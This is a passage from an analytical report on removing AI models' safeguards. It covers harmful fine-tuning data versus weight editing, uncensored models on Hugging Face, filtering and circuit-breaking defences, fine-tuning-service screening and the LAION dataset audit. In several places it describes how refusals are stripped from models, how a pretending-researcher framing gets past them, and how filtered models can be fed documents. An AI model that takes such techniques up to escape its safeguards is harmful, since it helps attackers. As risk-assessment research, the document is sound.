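Training on harmful data raised the share of answered requests by 57 percentage points, and weight editing raised it by 56. The samples are small and phrase matching is a crude measure, so this doesn't show that the methods are equally effective. But for someone who only wants to remove refusals, weight editing is a good substitute for harmful data.

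Weight editing can suppress a model's refusals, but it doesn't teach the model chemistry it never learned. A corpus of accurate and otherwise scarce technical text could therefore carry a substantial marginal risk, especially for models whose developers kept that knowledge out of pretraining. Weight editing doesn't teach a style either. Of the uncensored models, 3,446 advertise sexual or similarly explicit role-play, and a maker who wants a particular kind of erotic writing may need examples of it. Such examples are easy to find, however. Lin and colleagues count 28 harmful datasets that people copied from sites such as Reddit and role-play forums.

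### An example with invented numbers

Suppose people publish 1,000 altered models in a year, and 400 of them relied on public harmful data. Platforms then withdraw all such data. Of the 400 makers (one for each model), 340 use a substitute and 60, or 15%, have none and give up. The number of models prevented is:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.40 \times 0.15 = 60$$

Withdrawal prevents 6% of the altered models. An assessor who overlooked substitutes would have expected it to prevent 40%.

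Doubling either percentage doubles the result, so the assumption that could be furthest from the truth matters most. The next table, which also uses invented figures, shows how many of the 1,000 models withdrawal would prevent under other assumptions.

| Makers without a substitute | 200 models relied on the data | 400 relied on it | 600 relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 15% | 30 | 60 | 90 |
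| 50% | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Lin and colleagues found about 2,900 models, not counting compressed copies, that people had made by training, merging or weight editing. Of these, 454 (16%) are linked to harmful datasets, but only 637 of the 1,620 trained models list their data. If the other makers used harmful data as often as those who list theirs, the share would be 40%. It would be 65% if every merged model were also counted as relying on harmful data through the models that went into it. The share today is probably towards the lower end of this range, because weight editing has become much more common since the study.

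Nobody has measured what share of the makers of altered models would have no substitute for a particular corpus. It could be 2% or 50%, which changes the result by a factor of 25, while the uncertainty about reliance changes it by a factor of about four. A survey asking makers what they would have done without the corpus would therefore be more useful than another count of models, although they might not answer honestly.

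The share of harm prevented is probably smaller than the 6% share of models prevented, because someone who would have downloaded one of the 60 missing models can choose from the other 940. The makers who give up are also likely to be the least skilled, and their models might have attracted few users. The share of harm prevented would exceed 6% only if the 60 models offered something the others lacked, such as rare knowledge.

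The estimate also covers all harmful data together. Suppose the 400 makers used ten interchangeable corpora. If a platform withdraws one, its users move to the other nine and the number of models stays the same. Assessing each corpus separately would therefore show a marginal risk of about zero, even though withdrawing all ten would prevent 60 models. Real corpora are only partly interchangeable, but makers often combine them. Of the 637 models that list their data, 279 used more than one dataset. The most popular dataset, used for 87 models, was a collection of conversations without refusals, not a dataset of harmful content. An assessor should therefore estimate the marginal risk of both the single corpus and the group of similar corpora it belongs to.

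### Altered models in circulation

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories (pages with a model's files) on Hugging Face as of September 9, 2025, whose names, tags or descriptions included words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay". A role-play model may still refuse harmful requests, so the count probably includes some models that nobody altered to remove refusals. It also misses altered models with uninformative names. Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models at the time, so the count is less than half a percent of the total.

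Sokhansanj put 50 requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones, and had GPT-5 classify the answers. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. These averages come from different groups of models, so they don't show how much alteration changed any particular model. One unaltered DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%.

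Complying with a request in this test was not always harmful. Some requests were included because the answers would break Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. But the altered models were also far more willing to help with fraud, so the overall difference is real. It mostly reflects weight editing, since 15 of the 20 altered models have names that indicate it, usually with the word "abliterated". The 80.0% is therefore weak evidence about harmful datasets.

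Weight editing has since become the most common way to remove safeguards. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 weight-edited models, up from about 600 in 2024. It cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that weight-edited models outnumber those altered in other ways. In Lin and colleagues' data from July 2025, trained models outnumbered weight-edited ones by three to one. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 6,000 may include compressed copies, which Lin and colleagues counted separately. But free tools now automate weight editing, so a shift away from using harmful data is plausible.

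The highest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works against terrorist activity online. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the group reported in October 2026 that in late September Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. This is over three times Sokhansanj's figure from a year earlier. The number of altered models has surely grown, but the two counts used different searches, so comparing them doesn't show by how much.

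Tech Against Terrorism also gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make. It scored each model out of 100 for how consistently the model refused, with more weight on the most dangerous subjects. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and a weight-edited version scored about 3. Every weight-edited model failed the test. An earlier pilot had a similar result, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on such models.

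Many unaltered models also failed. Three in five of all the models tested failed, and closed models scored about as well as open-weight ones. The standard was strict, since a model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. One open-weight model was also at least seven times as likely to help when the testers claimed to be researchers instead of terrorists. Lying to an unaltered model is therefore another substitute for altering one, which lowers the marginal risk from altered models and from the data used to alter them.

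### Repositories, downloads and people

Repository counts can overstate the variety of altered models. About three-quarters of Lin and colleagues' 11,598 models are compressed copies of others, and in Sokhansanj's data one account hosts 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories. Compressed copies help users with laptops, but ten versions of one model don't mean that ten people needed harmful data to make them.

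Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of altered models, about as many as a single popular unaltered model had. Hugging Face counts downloads by repository and publishes no figures for individual users. A researcher who loads the same model on a new rented computer every night could add 30 downloads in a month, while a website operator might download it once and serve thousands of visitors. The total excludes copies from other platforms, and Sokhansanj could find no figures for 837 of the repositories.

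Download totals also depend on which models researchers include. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million altogether. Ten models account for nearly half of these, and at least five of the ten are ordinary base models such as Mistral 7B, with almost 20 million downloads. Base models never had safety training to remove, and developers use them for all kinds of work, so the 179 million total is not evidence of misuse.

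To measure harm, researchers would need to know what people ask the models and what they do with the answers. Open-weight models can run offline on a user's own computer, where nobody else sees the requests. Requests to models hosted online can sometimes be monitored. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics monitored requests to image tools running on Hugging Face and classified 73% as sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. This is much better evidence of harmful intent than a download count, but people may use language models very differently from image tools.

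### Evidence of misuse

Most of the documented misuse of altered language models is sexual or criminal rather than terrorist. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, of which 37 offered explicit role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and some of its prompts reportedly involved child sexual abuse. Lin and colleagues count "uncensored" role-play as malicious, although it is lawful between adults in many places. About 71% of the applications also offered models with safeguards or closed models, so they didn't depend entirely on altered ones.

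The same researchers found 32 relevant listings among the 16,106 they had collected from three underground forums. Most advertised applications, and the rest gave instructions for setting one up. Because they searched for the names of known models, they would have missed sellers who had renamed theirs, as the role-play service had. But 0.2% of listings does not suggest that altered models dominate online crime. WXXI News reports a few anecdotes from 2026, including people on X who said they had used weight-edited models to make pornography and a forum user who wanted help with scam calls.

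There is little evidence that terrorists use these models. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes one user of a pro-ISIS chat who allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives. It is unclear which model this was, whether its answers were correct, or whether the user did anything with them. CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. The organisation also acknowledges that its test shows only what a model will provide, and that someone might be unable to use the answer.

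GNET (2026), an academic network that studies extremism and technology, reports that extremist groups have repeatedly exploited leading AI models. It cites findings that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda and planning attacks. If ordinary models already give such groups much of what they want, altered models add less risk than their refusal scores suggest.

The lack of known attacks involving altered models is only weak evidence of safety, because private use is hard to detect. But investigators search suspects' computers, so if altered models had contributed to many attacks, some cases would probably be public by now.

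Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, is more concerned that models may encourage people than that they provide information. When Tech Against Terrorism asked a weight-edited Llama model how to radicalise someone, it opened with "A candid confession!" and listed 14 points, while the original model suggested seeing a mental health professional. A search engine may provide similar information, but without encouraging a lonely and angry person to pursue the idea. An estimate of marginal risk that compares only the information available would miss this effect. However, weight editing seems to be enough to produce it, so withdrawing harmful corpora would not prevent it.

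### What withdrawal would cost

Withdrawing a corpus also affects people who use it to make models safer, many of whom need far more data than an attacker does. An attacker may need only a handful of examples, but a filter has to learn to recognise many kinds of harm and which content to allow, so Nvidia's Aegis dataset has tens of thousands of labelled examples. Weight editing is the attacker's best substitute for a corpus, but it can't give developers those labels.

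Public datasets of harmful content also help with safety training, because developers can pair harmful prompts with safe responses, as Hsiung and colleagues did with prompts from BeaverTails. Without public datasets, large companies could pay people to write such prompts, but university groups and small developers would find this harder, and fewer outsiders could check the large companies' claims.

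Public data has also helped independent researchers find weaknesses. The harmful examples in the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo came from a public collection. An attacker could misuse the same collection, but it let the researchers warn OpenAI and everyone else that a fine-tuning service could undo safety training. Other researchers could repeat the experiment because the data was public.

The benefit to testing has limits. Makers of altered models can train on public test requests, and the models then do well on those requests because they have already seen them. To avoid this, Sokhansanj had a model draft new requests instead of using the popular test sets, then revised them by hand. Tech Against Terrorism's director, Adam Hadley, says its benchmark cost only $500. So a tester doesn't always need an existing dataset, although results from separate private tests are harder to compare.

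Unrestricted models have lawful uses too. Hunter says police may use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks, and Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research. Lin and colleagues found 229 open-source applications that used uncensored models, and judged only 14 malicious. Most of the others ran on a user's own computer for purposes such as processing documents or controlling a device by voice. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face argues that people shouldn't equate "abliterated" with "harmful", because a model that refuses dangerous requests may also refuse useful ones. His example is the company's investigation of the attack on its servers, where refusals obstructed legitimate work. That work may not have needed an altered model, though, since CBS News says only that the models Hugging Face used were Chinese and open-weight.

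Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that automates weight editing, argues that a few companies should not decide what everyone may ask, and that power will be entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models. His argument is strong for political speech, fiction and frank medical advice, but much weaker for instructions that could help one person kill many others. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) doesn't want a ban on open models either, but it would keep altered ones out of public repositories.

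These arguments apply much more to altered models than to harmful data. If weight editing lets criminals do without harmful corpora, it does the same for police officers, security researchers and novelists. Withdrawing a corpus would mainly hinder people who build filters, train models to refuse and test whether the training worked.

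## Protecting models against later training on harmful data

Withdrawing a harmful dataset does little to stop people who have substitutes for it, so developers have also looked for ways to make models harder to alter. A company that pretrains its own model can choose what goes into the pretraining data. Anyone who safety-trains a model can try to make its refusals persist through later training. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can check the data they upload and test the resulting models.

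### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data can keep biology related to bioweapons out of a model even when someone later tries to train the model on it. They measured this knowledge with a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover related topics, such as laboratory work with viruses.

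Their corpus had about 410 million documents, too many to examine closely, so the filter worked in two steps. First, a program searched each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had picked out of scientific papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the corpus. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then rated the rest, and the researchers removed those that scored above a chosen threshold. The second step was meant to keep harmless pages that happen to use technical words, such as advice on how to avoid spreading germs.

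The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strictest filter skipped the second step and dropped every document with two or more of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final stage that contained more science. A milder version used both steps in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any tampering. Guessing would give 25% on the biology tests.

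| Filtering | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Terms only, both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Terms only, then both steps in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both steps, both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. In this version, the researchers calculated which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. The models did better with the options shown, probably because the wording of the options gives clues. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, but subtler clues may remain. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

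Much of the removed text was probably harmless. The researchers also tried a filter that removed a document only if the small model rated it more likely than not to be on the dangerous subject, and it removed 0.94% of the main corpus. By that estimate, about nine-tenths of what the term search removed was ordinary biology and medicine. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a better trade-off from removing individual tokens rather than whole documents, though its classifier also picks out text by subject, including text that wouldn't help anyone do harm.

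Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. However, only developers who pretrain models can use filtering, and this project's pretraining runs cost up to $476,000. The models were also weak for their size. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full biology test, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering would affect a leading model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers, using 10,000 weight updates and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either.

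The attack was hard to withstand because the papers included some that experts had used to write the test questions. But the filter's terms came from the same collection, so the filter closely matched the knowledge that the test measures. A developer with a vaguer idea of what to remove would probably do worse.

In a University of Oxford announcement, Stephen Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper's wording is more cautious. It calls 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" of training and notes that an attacker could run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

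The researchers also tried adding false biology to the pretraining data, hoping a misinformed model would be even harder to teach. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

### Why public data matters more for a filtered model

A model that has only learned to refuse still contains harmful knowledge, so training it on a few harmful examples or editing its weights can make that knowledge accessible. Neither would be enough for a model whose training data was filtered to exclude the subject, because someone would have to supply enough accurate text to teach it the subject.

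O'Brien and colleagues suspect that harmful training text would be harder to get than the computing power. Their fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. The researchers who compiled the 24,453-paper collection reported that their datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and those papers are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. A collection of dangerous material would need rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how the effort put into such a collection relates to the damage it can do.

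The marginal risk of a corpus therefore depends on the models that people could train on it. Another thousand conversations in which an assistant answers improper questions would not teach a filtered model virology, but an accurate technical corpus could give an attacker training data that they couldn't easily make themselves. Filtering can produce such a corpus, since the removed documents are a collection on the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but, as a precaution, withheld the dataset of documents they had removed.

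A filtered model can also use technical documents in its prompt without being trained on them. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A person can therefore get around the filtering by giving such a model the right documents or a tool that searches for them.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could find the information without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model might explain a paper that a novice couldn't follow. But the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The experiment therefore shows that filtered models can look things up, but it provides little evidence about whether they can explain difficult material.

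A company that keeps its weights private could use this limit to its advantage by offering everyone a filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted users.

### Sexual, violent and drug-related material

The biology result probably doesn't extend to most sexual and violent text, because writing a threat or an abusive story doesn't require rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with two small models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of which had been pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. On average, variants of the filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than variants of the unfiltered one, and they were considerably more vulnerable to one kind of jailbreak. This supports the view that filtering can durably keep precise knowledge out of a model but can't durably prevent harmful tendencies, although results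 from models with 1.7 billion parameters are weak evidence about large ones.

Sexual and violent material is also harder to find and remove than text about biology. Biology has thousands of technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere, so a first search can look for those terms, whereas most violence is described in words that also appear in war reporting, crime novels and history lessons. Even after the material is removed, a model can reconstruct much of it from the rest of the corpus. *No Safe Dose* found that an image generator trained without unsafe pictures still produced some.

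Drug-related text falls on both sides of this division. Instructions for making a drug depend on precise chemistry, so filtering them out might work much as it did for biology, though a developer would have to decide how much legitimate chemistry to lose. Advice about taking drugs and boasts about selling them use everyday language and contain little that a model couldn't infer. Removing them would also remove harm-reduction advice, and fine-tuning could easily undo the benefit.

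Filtering sexual images out of training data seems to reduce misuse somewhat, judging by one widely used image generator. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on largely unfiltered web images, but for version 2 it removed images that scored high for explicit content. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that people used the filtered version less for sexual purposes, although changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may have contributed. The company seems to have returned to training on sexual images after a backlash. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that researchers could still get version 2 to produce explicit images.

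Child safety organisations recommend a stricter measure, which is to remove all pictures of children from datasets that also contain adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested this approach using a harmless stand-in for the abusive images. The best of more than 20 detection methods caught 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. Filtering made the model somewhat harder to misuse directly, but fine-tuning removed this protection and could do so even after perfect filtering. Filtering also made models worse at depicting harmless subjects such as playgrounds. The researchers conclude that such filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

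The contrast with biology is probably due to how much the model has to learn. An image generator can learn a visual concept from a few pictures, which are easy to find. A determined person can also avoid filtered generators altogether, because older unfiltered ones are still available, as *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) points out.

### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can also rewrite harmful text before pretraining instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite those with scores of 1 to 3. One page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The researchers turned the worst pages into refusal dialogues, and then those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

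Researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this data and gave each model ordinary safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Rate of compliance after training on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
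| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything. The researchers think a model that has never processed harmful text can't learn to respond to it properly. That may be right, but the safest pages are also fewer and less varied, which could have hurt the model in other ways. The table also doesn't show how much each kind of data contributes by itself, because the researchers added the different kinds in only one order.

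A further measure brought the rate down to about 8%. The researchers inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe pages during pretraining, so that the model learned to associate the marker with harm. As the model generates text, a program can then drop the continuations most likely to lead to the marker. When the researchers introduced the marker only during later fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, which supports their view that safety training works better when it starts early. However, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the program, which removes whatever part of the protection depends on it.

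Only developers who pretrain models can use rewriting, and it takes a lot of computing because a language model has to write the new text, which came to about 100 billion tokens in this study. Rewriting preserves more information than deletion does, and the models trained on rewritten text performed about as well on general tests as one trained on unfiltered text. The fine-tuning experiments used only mathematics problems, so they are good evidence that rewritten data protects a customer who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose, but they don't show that it would stop someone who trains the model on harmful answers.

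### The case for keeping some toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that developers should leave some toxic text in the corpus unaltered. They pretrained models with a billion parameters on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, varying the posts' share of the data from 0% to 25%. The base models generally became more toxic as the share rose, but the researchers could then make them less toxic than models trained on C4 alone.

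Their main tool was steering, which changes the model's internal calculations while it runs. Researchers find a direction in those calculations that corresponds to toxicity and shift them the opposite way. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model trained only on C4 scored 41.4 without steering and 36.3 with weak steering. The model with 10% toxic data started at 49.5 and fell to 16.3. It predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. With DPO, a common method of training on people's preferences between answers, the C4 model scored 38.9 and the other model 27.5. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two models' scores differed by less than two points.

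The proposed explanation is geometric. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions of two concepts, each of length 1, then their overlap is:

$$|v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Suppose a model's direction for toxicity overlaps with its direction for informal speech by 0.8. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then pushes it 0.8 units away from informal speech, and its jokes become stiff. If the overlap is only 0.2, a developer can push much harder before doing the same damage. In experiments with tiny models, Li and colleagues found that a pattern overlapped less with the others as the model saw more examples of it. They infer that a model needs enough toxic text to represent toxicity distinctly.

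*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) supports part of this argument. In its experiments, the most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it. Filtering for toxicity also lowered scores on most kinds of question answering. A developer who wants to build a moderation filter from a model therefore has good reason to keep some toxic text in its training data.

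The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the model trained with toxic data and on 46% for the C4 model. The 7.5-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so it may be due to chance. The C4 model wasn't free of toxic data either, since Mendu and colleagues' audit classified about 2% of C4 pages as toxic.

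Li and colleagues did not test whether the safer behaviour survives harmful fine-tuning, which matters most for an open-weight release. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without steering, and would then have the more toxic of the two models. The method therefore suits a company that runs its own model much better than one that releases the weights.

### Refusals meant to survive later training

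Developers who start from a finished model can't change its pretraining, but they can try to make its refusals harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with one such method, circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. It had done best in an earlier comparison of these methods.

Circuit breaking acts on a model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes on to the next. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, each list has 4,096 numbers for every token. The developer collects two sets of text, one harmless and one harmful, and records the states that each produces in the original model. They then train small additional sets of weights at several layers. For harmless text $b$, the training keeps the new state $h'$ close to the original state $h$. For harmful text $a$, it turns the new state until it is at right angles to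 the original. In simplified form, the training reduces this sum:

$$\lVert h'(b)-h(b)\rVert^2+\max\left(0,\ \cos\left(h'(a),h(a)\right)\right)$$

Suppose a state had only two numbers and a harmful request produced (3, 4). If training moved the state to (−4, 3), the old and new states would be at right angles, because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. Their cosine would then be zero, and so would the second part of the sum. If a harmless request produced (1, 2), any movement away from that state would increase the first part. This training aims to scramble the model's processing of harmful text, so that a harmful answer breaks down even if the model has begun to give it. Ordinary safety training mostly changes the opening words of an answer.

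The method takes much less compute than pretraining, and any developer with access to the weights can use it. It requires harmful text, so public corpora of such text help to build the defence as well as the attack. Before anyone tampered with the models, the method suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. It also stopped models from using biology papers in the prompt, which filtering couldn't do.

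But circuit breaking wore off quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles, probably because the knowledge is still in the weights and later training restores the model's access to it. A business could therefore remove the protection by accident while training on harmless data. Adding latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb the model's internal states to provoke bad answers and train it to resist, made little difference overall. A model with both filtering and circuit breaking did best across the attacks, but it still failed when the researchers both fine-tuned it and gave it the relevant documents.

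Researchers have often tested such defences too gently. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tried to restore biology knowledge by fine-tuning, and four of them stopped at 20 steps or fewer. Such short runs can show that a defence fails, but they provide very little evidence that one works. Most methods fail within a few hundred steps. For image generators, *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes a 2025 method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while letting the model learn from harmless ones. That is better, but still a small amount of training for a motivated attacker.

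TamperBench found that defended models did little better than an undefended one. Saad Hossain, who led the work, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe once others can modify it. A developer releasing open weights can reasonably use these defences to delay an attacker, but should assume that someone will remove the model's refusals.

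### Safeguards at a fine-tuning service

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can begin by screening each uploaded dataset with a classifier or a language model. However, Hossain and colleagues cite research in which harmful training data passed such screening.

Screening also rejects harmless files. Suppose customers upload 10,000 files, of which 100 are harmful, and the screen catches 90% of the harmful files but also flags 2% of the others (these figures are invented). It stops 90 harmful files and misses 10, but it also rejects 198 harmless ones, which make up more than two-thirds of all rejections. A stricter screen would miss fewer harmful files but reject more harmless ones, including files from clinics and moderation companies whose ordinary work involves unpleasant text. Letting customers appeal to a human reviewer would help those wrongly rejected, though the provider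 would have to pay for the reviews.

Removing only the flagged entries from a file is unsafe. If a careless business uploads 1,000 harmful entries and the screen finds 98% of them, the remaining 20 can still be enough to remove most of a model's refusals. It is better to hold back the whole file until someone has looked at it.

The provider can also mix safety examples (harmful requests followed by refusals) into the customer's data, so that the training also teaches the model to keep refusing. *Safety Pretraining* cites a 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding such examples during fine-tuning made models safer without making them less capable. The extra training costs money, and too many safety examples could make a model refuse harmless questions. If the customer's own data contains harmful answers, their effect may well outweigh that of the safety examples.

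Since the provider runs the training, it can also restrict what the training changes. Qi and colleagues, for example, penalised changes to the first few tokens of an answer. A person training a downloaded model would leave the penalty out.

Providers still need to test the finished model. Hossain and colleagues note that developers often evaluate only the original, which can overstate how safe the fine-tuned model is. Before a customer's model goes into use, the provider can compare its rate of harmful answers with the original's, and repeat the safety training or refuse to run the model if the rate has risen too far. This catches damage from benign fine-tuning, which screening can't detect because the file contains nothing harmful.

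A test can still miss changes on subjects it doesn't cover. A provider that keeps filtering requests and answers can block some of what the test missed, and it can withdraw the model if problems appear later.

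## Deciding how to release, host or withdraw a harmful corpus

Whoever publishes a dataset loses control of it once someone downloads it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw the model when something goes wrong. The most important decisions about a dataset therefore come before release. They are the responsibility of its steward, a term that covers anyone responsible for the dataset, whether its maker, a platform that hosts it or an institution that has taken it over. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) treats stewardship as lasting throughout a dataset's life, including its withdrawal.

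### Stating a purpose

A steward needs to know who will use the corpus and for what purpose, in enough detail to decide what to leave out. A purpose like "supporting AI safety research" would justify including almost anything, while "training filters to recognise threats in chat messages" justifies including threats but not instructions for making drugs.

People often find good uses for a dataset that its makers didn't expect, and a narrow stated purpose excludes those uses. People can also ignore the stated purpose. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced three datasets of faces and people through nearly 1,000 research papers. They found 41 derivatives, 21 of which enabled new applications that could raise ethical concerns. One added face masks to the pictures, which helps researchers build systems that recognise people with covered faces.

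The steward can use the corpus's stated purpose to test each part of it. If nobody can name a user who needs a category of entries, the steward should remove that category or admit that the corpus has a different purpose.

### Auditing the contents

Labelling a random sample shows fairly well what is common in a corpus. Labelling a larger sample also finds rarer material, but it exposes more people to content that may upset them. A steward might be tempted to skip this audit when the corpus has an obviously good purpose.

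The NudeNet dataset contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and researchers use it to train programs that detect nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the charity found nearly 680 images in NudeNet that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. That is about one image in 1,000, and the charity didn't search for abuse images that were new to it. The dataset had been available since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

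If an outsider finds material that the documentation rules out, the audit was too shallow. But even a large, careful random sample will usually miss illegal images.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with the text that accompanied each image. It doesn't contain the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it must first download them. The nonprofit LAION (2024) built it from Common Crawl data so that researchers could study and reproduce the training of large image models, whose makers often keep their data secret. Companies also used it, most famously for Stable Diffusion.

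LAION tried to filter out child sexual abuse material before it published the index, but knew that filters could fail. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION's leaders discussed this possibility in 2021. The AI Incident Database reproduces an admission posted on LAION's chat server that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

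In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the dataset, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied largely on hash matching. A hash is a short code, computed from a file, that can be used to identify it. Child-protection organisations authorised to handle abuse images keep lists of hashes of known material, and approved partners can compare a dataset with those lists without viewing any images. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse images, and the Canadian centre confirmed matches where it could.

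LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected links. It complained that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since LAION could have acted sooner with earlier notice. But it could also have asked child-protection organisations for hash lists before releasing the index.

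LAION did so in 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian centre together supplied more than 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied others. LAION had already computed hashes of the images in its dataset in early 2023, to stop anyone from inserting false pictures, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It found and removed 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 from Stanford's report.

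On August 30, 2024, LAION released the cleaned index as Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. It removed about 65 million links from one version because its software rated them as very likely explicit and their text contained suspicious keywords. It removed about 176 million from the other, which took out most of the remaining sexual material. Because both versions leave out far more than the few links that led to abuse images, someone who still holds the old index can compare it with the new one and delete everything that was removed without learning which links those were.

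LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound, but this bound covers only images that were on the lists by July 2024. LAION also thinks 1,228 of the links were probably dead, because Stanford had validated only 1,008 as live, though links that nobody validated may still have worked. Thiel's hashes alone matched 1,714 links. His larger figure of 3,226 includes candidates that no outside body had confirmed, so the true number remains uncertain.

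### Why such a small share is serious

The 2,236 links were about one in 2.6 million. Suppose a careful steward had checked 10,000 links at random. The chance of coming across even one of them would have been:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2{,}600{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.004$$

That is 0.4%, so the audit would almost certainly have found nothing. Yet if all the links worked, a developer who downloaded 1% of the dataset would have collected about 22 of the images, and one who downloaded the whole dataset would have collected all of them. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who downloaded the whole dataset has abuse images "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it".

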